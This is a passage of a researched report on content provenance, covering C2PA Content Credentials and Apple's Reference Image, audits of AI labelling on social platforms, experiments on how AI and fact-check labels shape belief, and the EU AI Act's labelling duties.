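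The signature fixes some faults of earlier self-declared labels. Thousands of websites copied the same false P3P string, and anyone could paste ICRA's code into a page it didn't describe. A Content Credential copied to another picture fails the check because its hash doesn't match that picture. Nobody can edit the record on its way to the reader without detection, and an impostor can't sign as the Millbrook paper without the paper's key. A signer caught lying also can't easily deny making the statement, whereas ICRA's labels carried no proof of who had written them.

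Automatic records also solve part of ICRA's "why bother?" problem. Bell only has to press the shutter, and a person using an AI generator gets a record without asking for one. The work and expense fall mainly on manufacturers and newsrooms.

But the conformance programme only makes it harder to get a camera to sign a false record, and a dishonest publisher can still sign a false caption about what the camera captured. If someone deletes a truthful record and no database holds a copy, a validator cannot recover it.

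## How much provenance data reaches the reader, 2024–2026

A reader sees a label based on Content Credentials only if every step from signing to display works, so losses compound from one step to the next.

Suppose that cameras and generators sign 50% of the files people post, that 40% of the signed files still have their record when a platform's software looks for it, and that the platform labels 30% of those. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. Out of 1,000 files, 500 start with a record, 200 keep it and 60 (6%) get a label. The labeled share would rise to 12% if every camera and generator signed its files, or to 20% if platforms instead displayed every record they received. The second change also involves far fewer companies.

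### Cameras, phones and AI generators

Sony and Fujifilm followed Leica and Nikon in adding support for the C2PA standard in 2024, and Panasonic joined the coalition behind it in 2025. PetaPixel asked every camera maker why progress was slow. The makers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers wanted more cameras to support it first.

Phones matter more, because most people take their pictures with them. Samsung adopted the standard on its Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025, but the phones added a provenance record to a picture only if the owner had edited it with AI. PetaPixel called this backward, since the scheme's original purpose was to prove that a photograph was real. The records let platforms label AI edits by people who weren't hiding them, but didn't help anyone who needed to show that a picture was genuine.

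Google began building provenance into its phone cameras in 2025, according to Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real*. The article also names Canon among the makers of standalone cameras that use the standard. These announcements show which phones and cameras can sign photos, but not how many of the photos people take have a provenance record.

AI generators can mark every output automatically, but their coverage also has gaps. When OpenAI released its Sora video app in 2025, it added Content Credentials to the app's videos but not to videos made with the version for software developers. Meta has sat on C2PA's steering committee since 2024, yet its Meta AI generator did not seem to add Content Credentials to any of its output in March 2026.

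### Apple's separate scheme

Apple stayed out of photo authentication until 9 September 2026, when it announced Apple Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). The feature does not use C2PA. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout expected roughly 1.5 billion iPhones to get it (*The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*). But the feature needs a new camera sensor, and the cheapest phone with that sensor costs $1,199.

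The photographer has to switch on a special camera mode. The sensor then signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone can handle them. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's servers, one from before the shot and one from after, so a viewer knows the earliest and latest times it could have been taken. If the photographer later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it. A viewer compares this reference picture with the published one to see what has changed.

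In a technical paper on the feature, Apple (2026) criticised systems based on C2PA for signing the picture only after the phone's software has processed it, which means a compromised phone can alter it first. Apple also noted that viewers can miss a failure anywhere in the later chain of edits, and that the record may tie the picture to a particular person or device. The first criticism fits Buchanan's demonstration, in which a fake passed as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app. But Apple's scheme is narrower than C2PA's. It shows what the sensor captured, but doesn't record who edited the picture or which newspaper published it.

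Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights group WITNESS, helped write C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before launching its Reference Image feature. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) rated the capture method the most reliable yet and praised Apple for not linking trust in a picture to the photographer's identity. He also noted that Apple's paper doesn't mention any check for photographs of a screen, though photographing a screen is one of the easiest ways to get a real camera to sign a fake.

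Few people will see a reference image soon. At launch, Apple did not offer the feature in China, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them. Other companies' apps can display the images on Apple's operating systems, but each developer has to add support. A newsroom that wants to handle photos from both iPhones and Sony cameras now has to support two systems. Apple also promised to add Google's SynthID watermark to most AI-edited images later in 2026.

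### News photographs

News organisations have the strongest reason to sign their material, and some of their equipment can now do so. In 2025, Sony released the first camcorder that supports the standard. Kodera's article on AI disinformation and the war in Ukraine, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), reports on a provenance summit held in Tokyo in October 2025. Photographs increasingly arrive at Japanese broadcasters with a provenance record. Video is harder because the record has to pass through many systems before broadcast. Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the standard, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use to cut reports do not. A station's archive, video servers and encoders also need to support it. Kodera's list of steps for broadcasters includes measuring how many records survive their own production process.

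IPTC's crawler fetches pictures from news sites around the world and checks each one for an embedded provenance record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* shows that by 1 July 2026 the crawler had found records on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The first of the four crawls, on 19 May, had found four images with records.

Even the figure of 15 overstates how much the news industry signs its pictures. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's website. Six had signatures from OpenAI's certificate, which suggests that they came from its image generator, and the others had signatures from IPTC, Adobe or the design company Canva. None had a camera maker's or a newspaper's signature. IPTC's advice partly explains the missing camera signatures, because it tells newsrooms to remove earlier records before publication. But it also tells them to sign the picture again under their own name, so it doesn't explain the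 missing newspaper signatures.

The figure covers only the sites IPTC crawls, and the crawler would miss a record that a newspaper keeps in an online database and links to with a watermark. Neither limit is likely to matter much when the share is this low. A reader checking news photographs with a browser extension would have to look at hundreds to find one with a record.

### How platforms lose records

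When someone uploads a picture, a social network usually makes smaller copies for different screens. The program that makes them saves the pixels but drops the provenance record unless an engineer has configured it to keep the record. If the program copies the record over, the new file fails validation because its hash no longer matches, as happened to one of the 15 images in IPTC's crawl. A platform could check the original and then sign every copy, as a newspaper does, but it would have to do so for an enormous number of uploads.

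Platforms also delete metadata deliberately. A phone can store the coordinates of its owner's home in a photograph, and removing all the metadata is simpler than identifying the dangerous parts.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only for "internal purposes". A platform can also show a label based on the data and then delete the data from the file. Readers then see the label but can't inspect the data behind it, and anyone who downloads the file and posts it elsewhere shares it without the data.

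The last cause is that generators and platforms don't all store and look for provenance data in the same place. IPTC maintains a field called Digital Source Type for recording how a picture was made. OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA record, while Meta AI puts it in the picture's ordinary, unprotected metadata. A platform that checks only one of these places misses the data stored in the other.

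Google and Meta both read an unsigned IPTC metadata field to label AI images (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*). This helps them identify more AI images, but a label based on an unsigned field is no better protected than an ICRA content rating.

### What the upload tests found

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight large social platforms with the default settings. The Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", and they had to click to find it in the video's description.

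A single video can't be used to measure how often a platform fails. It is better evidence about metadata stripping than about a human moderator's decisions, though, because software applies the same stripping routine to every upload. The test was slightly unfair to some of the companies, since Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for AI images, and Snapchat seems to have had no connection with Content Credentials.

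Indicator ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said the labelling work would improve with time.

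Labeling had improved by the second audit, except at Instagram. For that audit, which Indicator published on 18 March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The table compares the results in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with what each company had announced.

| Platform | What the company had announced | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
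|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Content Credentials labels for AI video (2024) | 67% |
| Pinterest | Labels for AI images (April 2025) | 67% |
| YouTube | Help for people to see how content was made (September 2024) | About 50% |
| TikTok | Content Credentials labels for AI video (2024) | About a third |
| Instagram | Labels for AI images (2024) | 14% (15 of 105) |

The two best scores probably reflect a mismatch between the metadata that generators write and the metadata that platforms can read. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, because it reads C2PA records and not the ordinary metadata field. Pinterest reads both and recognised images from OpenAI and Meta, but it couldn't interpret the more complex records that Google writes. If each of the three generators made a third of the files, a platform that labels everything from two of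 them and nothing from the third will score 67%.

Instagram read the ordinary field and ignored C2PA records, so on the same assumption it could have labelled at most about a third of the posts. It labelled less than half of those, which means it also missed many pictures from Meta's own generator.

IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. LinkedIn's and Pinterest's results support his claim about talent, since each had solved the part of the problem that the other hadn't.

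Both audits tested an easy case, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them and nobody tried to remove the marks. Platforms would label a smaller share of a forger's files. Neither audit measured how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs.

AI Forensics, a group that audits platforms, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram, which included strangers' posts made with any tool. Among posts with AI imagery, about half on TikTok and 23% on Instagram had a label. The Instagram figure is weak because it represents three of 13 posts. The TikTok figure includes labels that creators added themselves, often buried in a long list of hashtags.

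### Changes since the March audit

By the time TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, it had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it doesn't show how many labels came from provenance records. There is also no count of the AI videos TikTok missed. A committee seat gives a company a say in the standard but, as Meta's example shows, doesn't oblige the company to use it.

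YouTube has given Content Credentials more weight. It now labels videos automatically when its software detects AI, and a creator who disagrees can change the label. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* explains that the creator cannot change it if YouTube's own tools made the video or if a C2PA record shows that it is entirely AI-made. This rule is a sensible use of strong evidence, but it also gives anyone who wants to avoid the label a reason to delete the record before uploading, because YouTube then has only its detector to rely on.

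Other platforms are adding labels that don't need provenance records. X began testing automatic detection of AI posts in November 2026, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). Instagram offers creators an optional tag for accounts that post AI content. EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* covers both the tag and a warning from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that Meta "must do more" about deceptive AI content.

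### "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" when its software found a standard AI marker in the file or the person posting disclosed AI use. Photographers soon saw the label on real photographs. The Jerusalem Post reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, was among those who complained, and that he suspected Adobe's software had caused the label to appear.

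He was probably right. Photoshop's generative fill tool uses AI to replace part of a picture. PetaPixel found that using it to remove a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Photoshop had correctly recorded that the photographer used an AI tool, but Meta displayed this as "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that AI had made the whole picture.

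On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) criticized the change. Meta's examples showed the new label on pictures that looked fully AI-made, which nobody had complained about, and PetaPixel expected that photographers who used Photoshop would still fare worse under the system than people who used full AI generators.

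The complaint is fair, because a photographer who removed a speck and kept the metadata got a label, while someone who posted a wholly invented scene from a tool that added no markers did not. Photographers could avoid the label by deleting the metadata, so Meta had given honest users a reason to remove provenance data from their photos.

Meta later moved the label for pictures that people had only edited with AI into the post's menu. It also puts the "AI info" label for ads made with its own AI tools in the ad's three-dot menu, or at the top of the ad if the picture includes a photorealistic AI-made person. Minor changes such as colour correction get no label. This spares photographers and advertisers unfair accusations, but few people will open a menu to find out whether somebody altered a picture, and some edits change its meaning completely.

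### How often readers open a label

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports unusually large figures on what happens after a label appears. They cover 1 to 29 October 2024, when the "AI info" label was already in use.

| | Labelled items seen | Times a label appeared | Taps and other actions on labels | Appearances per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Over 360 million | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 15,000 |
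| Instagram | Over 330 million | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 17,000 |
| Threads | Over 730,000 | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 300 |

Meta described this as "notable user engagement". On Instagram, people acted on a label about once in every 17,000 times it appeared. The much higher rate on Threads may reflect how rare labels were there, though the figures don't show why. Meta counted a view whenever its software displayed the label, whether or not the person noticed it. The low rate shows that hardly anyone saw the explanation behind the label, and that explanation was the point of the July change. It doesn't prove that people ignored the label, because someone can read and understand its two words without tapping.

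Instagram's poor audit results and Meta's total of more than 690 million labelled items on Facebook and Instagram can both be accurate. Meta counted the posts it had labelled, including those whose owners disclosed AI use themselves, while Indicator counted the posts Meta should have labelled but didn't.

LinkedIn shows readers more provenance data. Its "CR" badge opens a panel listing the camera or software used, the date, the organisation that issued the record and whether anyone used generative AI, according to DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?*.

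On 6 October 2026 the British government announced a trial of the C2PA standard on some of its digital content over the following weeks. The aim was to let the public, journalists and fact-checkers confirm that a picture or video came from the government. To do so, they have to use a separate website, such as Adobe's free Inspect tool. A journalist with a suspicious ministerial video might well do this. Most people who see the same video on their phones won't, and if the platform strips metadata, the tool will have no embedded record to read.

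## How labels change what readers believe, 2017–2026

Few posts carry a provenance label, and hardly anyone opens one. But platforms have put warnings on posts since 2017, so researchers have had time to study how labels affect the people who see them. The results are easy to misread because the studies measure different things. A reader can notice a label but ignore it, or trust a newspaper more because of it without getting better at telling true stories from false ones.

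### Facebook's "disputed" flags

In March 2017 Facebook began adding the alert "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that its partner fact-checkers had rejected. Fortune (2017) reported that clicking the alert opened a pop-up that referred readers to the fact-checkers' websites for an explanation. Readers could see that a story was disputed but needed several clicks to find out why.

By May 2017, Ingram had relayed a Guardian report that flagging sometimes had the opposite of the effect Facebook wanted (*Facebook's Fact Checking Can Make Fake News Spread Even Faster*). Such cases prove little, because a flagged story might have spread just as far without the flag.

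Facebook dropped the flags that December. Lyons explained in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* (2017) that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs". Firstpost gave another reason, that the flags had buried critical information. Facebook instead attached related articles, including fact-checks, to doubtful stories. This required only one fact-checker's review, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Drops "Disputed" Flags, Cites Bias Among Users* (2017), so Facebook could act sooner.

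The practical reasons have held up better than the psychological one, that flags entrench beliefs. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that Facebook's flag reduced belief in false headlines about twice as much when the headlines suited people's politics as when they didn't. If flags entrenched beliefs, they should have done so for the headlines that suited people's politics. A well-known 2010 experiment found that corrections could backfire among strong conservatives, but later studies did not find the same effect.

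### The implied truth effect

Pennycook and colleagues worried more about stories without flags. Inventing a false story is much quicker than checking one, so most false stories never get a flag, and readers may assume that an unflagged story has passed a check.

That assumption is reasonable. Suppose a reader expects half of 100 headlines to be true, and fact-checkers check 40 of them, 20 true and 20 false, and flag the false ones. That leaves 50 true and 30 false headlines unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged headline is true rises from 50% to 62.5%. The reader is right to trust unflagged headlines more on average, but will also trust the 30 false ones more. If the fact-checkers also marked the 20 true headlines as true, 30 true and 30 false headlines would remain unmarked, and the chance that an unmarked headline is true would be 50% again.

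In the summer of 2017, researchers tested how Facebook's flag on false headlines affected what people believed. They recruited 5,271 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each person to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no flags, and the other saw the flag on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flags lowered ratings of flagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of unflagged headlines, both true and false, by 0.011. Both effects are very small, perhaps because many people missed the flag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing flag meant, 21.5% thought somebody had checked and verified the headline.

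A second experiment, in 2019, stamped "FALSE" in red across the headline's picture. The 1,568 participants were all willing to share political content on social media. Without any labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group that saw the stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

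The warnings still did more good than harm, because the average across all the false headlines in that group was about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. But the second effect would probably shrink. The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, which gave them a good reason to take a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true. In the example above, if fact-checkers checked only 5% of headlines, an unstamped one would be true 51.3% of the time, barely more than before. Nobody knows whether ordinary users realize how little fact-checkers check.

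Adding "TRUE" stamps to most of the true headlines removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it, as the researchers' model had predicted. A platform would struggle to do the same because fact-checkers have few true claims to stamp.

### How well warnings work

Warnings reduce belief in the stories that carry them. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, describe substantial research in which fact-check labels reliably made people less likely to believe or share misinformation, whatever their politics. But the research summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the effects as modest and dependent on the wording and on whether people trust whoever issued the warning.

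Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, compared several kinds of warning in a single trial in March 2025. Its report *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) describes how 6,000 British adults judged 15 posts, five of them false, in a simulated social media feed. Some saw a label on every false post attributing the verdict to fact-checkers, AI or other users. Others took a short quiz beforehand on how to spot false content.

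The quiz worked substantially better than the labels, even though the labels identified exactly which posts were false. Combining the quiz, a reminder halfway through the feed and a fact-checkers' label worked best, raising people's accuracy scores on false posts by 18.6%. Notes from other users, the kind Meta has been replacing American fact-checkers with, had no significant effect on their own. Ofcom's version of these notes included an explanation but said that the information "might be fake", while the other labels called it fake, so the weaker wording may explain some of the difference.

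None of the labels or quizzes made people significantly better or worse at judging true posts. This is reassuring, because another worry about warnings is that they make people doubt everything. It is also mild evidence against the implied truth effect, which should have made the unlabelled true posts more believable. The effect is more dangerous when it makes unlabelled false posts more believable, but the trial couldn't test this because every false post in the labelled feeds had a label. Ofcom also paid people for each correct answer, which social networks don't do.

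### "AI-generated" labels and true claims

An AI label describes only how a picture was made, and the claim beside it may well be true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether readers judge the claim separately from the label.

In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 posts. Each post paired an AI-made or human-made picture with a true or false claim, and there were six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with labels missing from some AI-made pictures and added to some human-made ones. The table compares both labelled groups with the unlabelled group.

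| Picture | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More correct answers |
| AI-made | True | Fewer correct answers |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct answers |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. If labels had made people more careful, their answers should have improved for every kind of post, but they didn't. The benefit was small, with people correctly rejecting false claims with AI-made pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

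The researchers also calculated how well people told true claims from false ones, after adjusting for any general tendency to believe or doubt. People scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, where 0 means guessing. For someone with no such tendency, that is roughly the difference between getting 59% and 58% of answers right. The drop is only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the labels didn't help than that they did harm.

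This result depends partly on the mix of posts. Half of the AI-made pictures came with true claims, so a reader who took the label as a sign of falsehood would be wrong half the time. The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired AI pictures with true claims, so they had to rewrite the captions of false ones. In a feed where realistic AI pictures of politicians nearly always accompany false claims, the same assumption would usually be right. It would become less reliable as honest publishers used more AI illustrations.

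People who saw only some AI-made pictures labelled were more likely to believe claims with AI-made pictures, both true and false, than people who saw every such picture labelled. Overall, incomplete labelling made no significant difference to how well people told true claims from false ones. Real platforms are closer to incomplete labelling, since all those in Indicator's audits failed to label many AI posts.

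#### Pictures without a label

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, involving 11,044 people in total, with similar results. AI labels made people less willing to believe and share political posts, even when the claims were true. Labelling only some of the AI-made pictures made the unlabelled ones look more authentic.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured this spillover among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six of them with pictures made or altered with AI, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. One group saw three of the AI pictures labelled "AI-generated", another saw three labelled "Misleading", and the third saw no labels. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI pictures that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled pictures by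 about 0.05.

An effect of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any one reader, but it applies to every picture without a label, which on most platforms is nearly all of them. As with fact-checks, part of the extra trust is justified, but a forger who deletes the metadata also benefits from it.

The evidence on spillover is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels on headlines had no such effect on unlabelled headlines. They suggest labels may affect pictures and text differently. Altay and Gilardi also found that people trusted labelled headlines less, even true ones, because they assumed AI had written the whole article.

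### Persuasion, sharing and trust in the author

An AI label can make a written article seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a random sample of British adults, whereas most such experiments rely on volunteers from online panels. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw the same article without one. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy but had little effect on anything else.

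In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups, probably because readers can weigh an argument whoever wrote it. A photograph of a flood is different, because it is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it.

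Labels can also change what readers think of the author. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Readers trusted a host less when they were told that AI had written the profile, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

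*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI on social media, cites work by Li and Lu on publishers' stated reasons for using AI. People responded better to an AI-made news picture when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used AI to save money. AI-made pictures still reduced trust in the publisher somewhat compared with photographs.

Research is inconsistent on whether AI labels reduce sharing. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises work in which labels that only described a post as AI-made reduced belief but hardly changed whether people said they would engage with it. Labels that warned of possible deception discouraged sharing more. But in the experiments with 11,044 people, plain AI labels did reduce willingness to share.

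Copenhagen Business School reports that in its researchers' studies, identical content drew less engagement when it had an AI label. The drop was smaller for content that people had only enhanced with AI. *Made with AI* (2025), which combined six experiments with TikTok data from after AI disclosures began, also found a drop in engagement. Viewers felt less connected to creators who used AI because they thought those creators had made less effort. Quality and fear of manipulation did not explain the drop.

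A creator who discloses AI use can therefore lose some of their audience, whereas hiding it has no penalty unless the platform finds out. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines platforms' labelling in the EU, notes that this could discourage disclosure. Creators can also lose viewers for labelling harmless videos that were never likely to deceive anyone.

### What readers make of provenance records

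Content Credentials can show a picture's whole history, while an AI label gives a single fact about it. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) reports an early test of whether showing this history helps. The researchers built an imitation of Twitter and asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to rate nine pictures and videos, first without provenance records and then with them. Clicking an icon on a picture opened a panel that listed who had made and edited the picture.

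The records helped most with composites, which combined several pictures to show something that never happened. People's agreement with false claims about these images fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale. The panel displayed the original pictures, so people could see what the editor had done.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records were invalid or incomplete. A record was incomplete if someone had used an editing program that didn't support the standard. The researchers deliberately didn't explain "invalid" or "incomplete", because social networks seldom explain new labels. The table shows how trust changed on the same five-point scale. "Honest" media matched the claim beside them.

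| Provenance record | Change in trust, honest media | Change in trust, misleading media |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, in a feed with only intact records | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 |
| Intact, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

An invalid record lowered trust in a genuine picture by more than a point. People confused whether the record was intact with whether the picture was true. In this experiment, "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record on purpose, but real validators give the same result when a website shrinks a photograph. A platform that displayed every broken record would therefore discredit many genuine pictures.

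The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone rated the same posts twice in the same order, so some people may have changed their ratings just because they saw the posts again. That can't explain the whole pattern, since ratings of honest media hardly changed in the feed with only intact records. Each kind of record also always appeared with the same few pictures, so those pictures may have affected the exact size of the drop.

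#### Trust in the publisher

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran the largest later experiment, surveying 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024 for *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. Participants saw previews of real news stories with either no provenance information, a Content Credentials logo, a short list of facts about the picture, or a full panel that also described edits and checks. They then rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale.

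Compared with no information, the logo raised trust by 0.13 of a point, the short list by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States, the logo alone made no difference. Outlets that people distrusted, such as *The Sun*, gained slightly more trust than respected ones such as BBC News. In an earlier BBC trial, 83% of participants said the information increased their trust and 96% found it useful.

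These results give publishers a reason to display provenance, which few earlier schemes could offer, but they don't show that readers became better judges. The researchers used only genuine stock and news photographs, so readers had no fakes to detect. When the researchers couldn't find a detail about a picture, they made one up, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. Readers' trust rose even though they couldn't tell that some of the information was invented. A dishonest publisher might have gained just as much from an impressive panel of invented details.

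*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, warns that viewers may mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. FORRT, which promotes the replication of research, lists a request for someone to repeat the experiment independently. According to the request, the effect may depend on wording, country and how well people understand what C2PA does and doesn't establish.

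Neither experiment shows how readers treat an unsigned photograph in a feed full of signed ones. Feng and colleagues gave every post in their second round a record, and Trattner and colleagues gave all three stories from an outlet the same amount of information. Young and colleagues still listed this as a question for research in February 2026. The answer matters most to eyewitnesses and freelancers without signing tools.

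### From experiments to ordinary feeds

Most of these experiments made labels hard to miss. Feng and colleagues showed people how the provenance panel worked and highlighted each post in turn. Höltervennhoff and colleagues briefly delayed their questions so that people would look at the post first. They also found that many participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

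Even people who are looking for labels can be mistaken about them. In the group where every AI-made picture was labelled and no photograph was, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI pictures, and 48.9% thought some photographs had been labelled by mistake. The question itself may have suggested these errors. Yet 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real social media, so a label's popularity is poor evidence that it helps people judge claims.

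Studies of real behaviour tend to find smaller effects. Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that warning labels on Twitter made no overall difference to how much people interacted with posts, although well-explained labels could reduce interaction. Google's test of the browser badge and the NewsGuard field experiment also found little or no average effect when people browsed as usual.

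The TikTok data in *Made with AI* come closest to a field test of AI labels, but they measure engagement, not belief. A viewer who stops liking a creator's videos may still believe them. None of the experiments on AI labels or provenance records described here randomly withheld labels from some users of a live platform and then asked both groups what they believed.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes a test that would follow one picture from its creation to a disputed decision, such as whether a newsroom should publish it. Each reviewer would see only the evidence they would normally have. Researchers would then score the decision instead of counting how often the provenance record survived.

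## Laws that require AI labels, 2025–2026

C2PA can only ask its members to sign files and show the records to readers, but governments can require it. China began requiring labels on AI-made content on 1 September 2025 and India on 20 February 2026. The EU and California followed on 2 August 2026. All four laws bind the companies behind AI generators, but they differ on whether a social network must keep the label and show it to users.

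### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers (the companies that build AI generators) and deployers (the people and organisations that use them). Providers must give the audio, images, video and text their systems produce a machine-readable mark that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain kinds of AI-written text, so readers depend on deployers for a visible label.

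Suppose a hardware shop in Cork uses an AI generator to make a realistic picture of the high street under water, and posts it to sell sandbags. The Act counts the picture as a deepfake because the term covers places and events as well as people. The generator's maker must mark the file, and the shop must say that AI made the picture by the time people first see it. A teenager who posts the same picture as a joke has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "personal non-professional activity" (IPTC, 2026).

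The narrower disclosure duty for text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that the review must be genuine and documented. The marking duty also has exceptions. The European Commission says its guidelines exclude source code, and the law firm Paul, Weiss lists spell-checking, format conversion and minor cropping among the exempt edits.

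Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers got extra time for older systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in a recital that companies already selling a generator needed four months to adapt. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives their deadline as 2 December 2026. Deployers got no extra time.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises generators that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most deployers, so the shop in Cork would answer to an Irish regulator.

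### The code of practice

The Act says that marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't name a technique. The details are in a voluntary code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission organised. Companies that sign the provider section promise to do the following:

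- They put two marks in images, audio, video and documents. One is signed, time-stamped metadata saying that AI made or changed the content, and the other is a watermark.
- They watermark plain text of 200 tokens or more, which is roughly 150 words. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so one mark is enough.
- They offer a free detector and delete whatever people submit to it straight after the check.
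- They keep any metadata marks they find in files that users feed into their systems, as far as they can.
- They make their detectors work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027.

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC says no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata. Companies had been free to ignore C2PA, but it is now the obvious way to comply with part of a European law.

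Signatories must test whether their marks survive compression, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks. The code calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure, and each company can use its own benchmarks until there are recognised industry ones. Regulators can review the results, but readers have no simple way to compare different companies' watermarks.

The deployer section covers the visible label. Signatories use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent, and place it where people will notice it without clicking. On a video, it must appear at the start and again after advertising breaks. PPC Land reports that in user tests in several EU countries, people noticed every version of the icon but understood it better when it included words such as "AI generated". Bontcheva and colleagues stress that the label indicates the content's origin, not whether it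 is trustworthy. Readers in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues missed this distinction.

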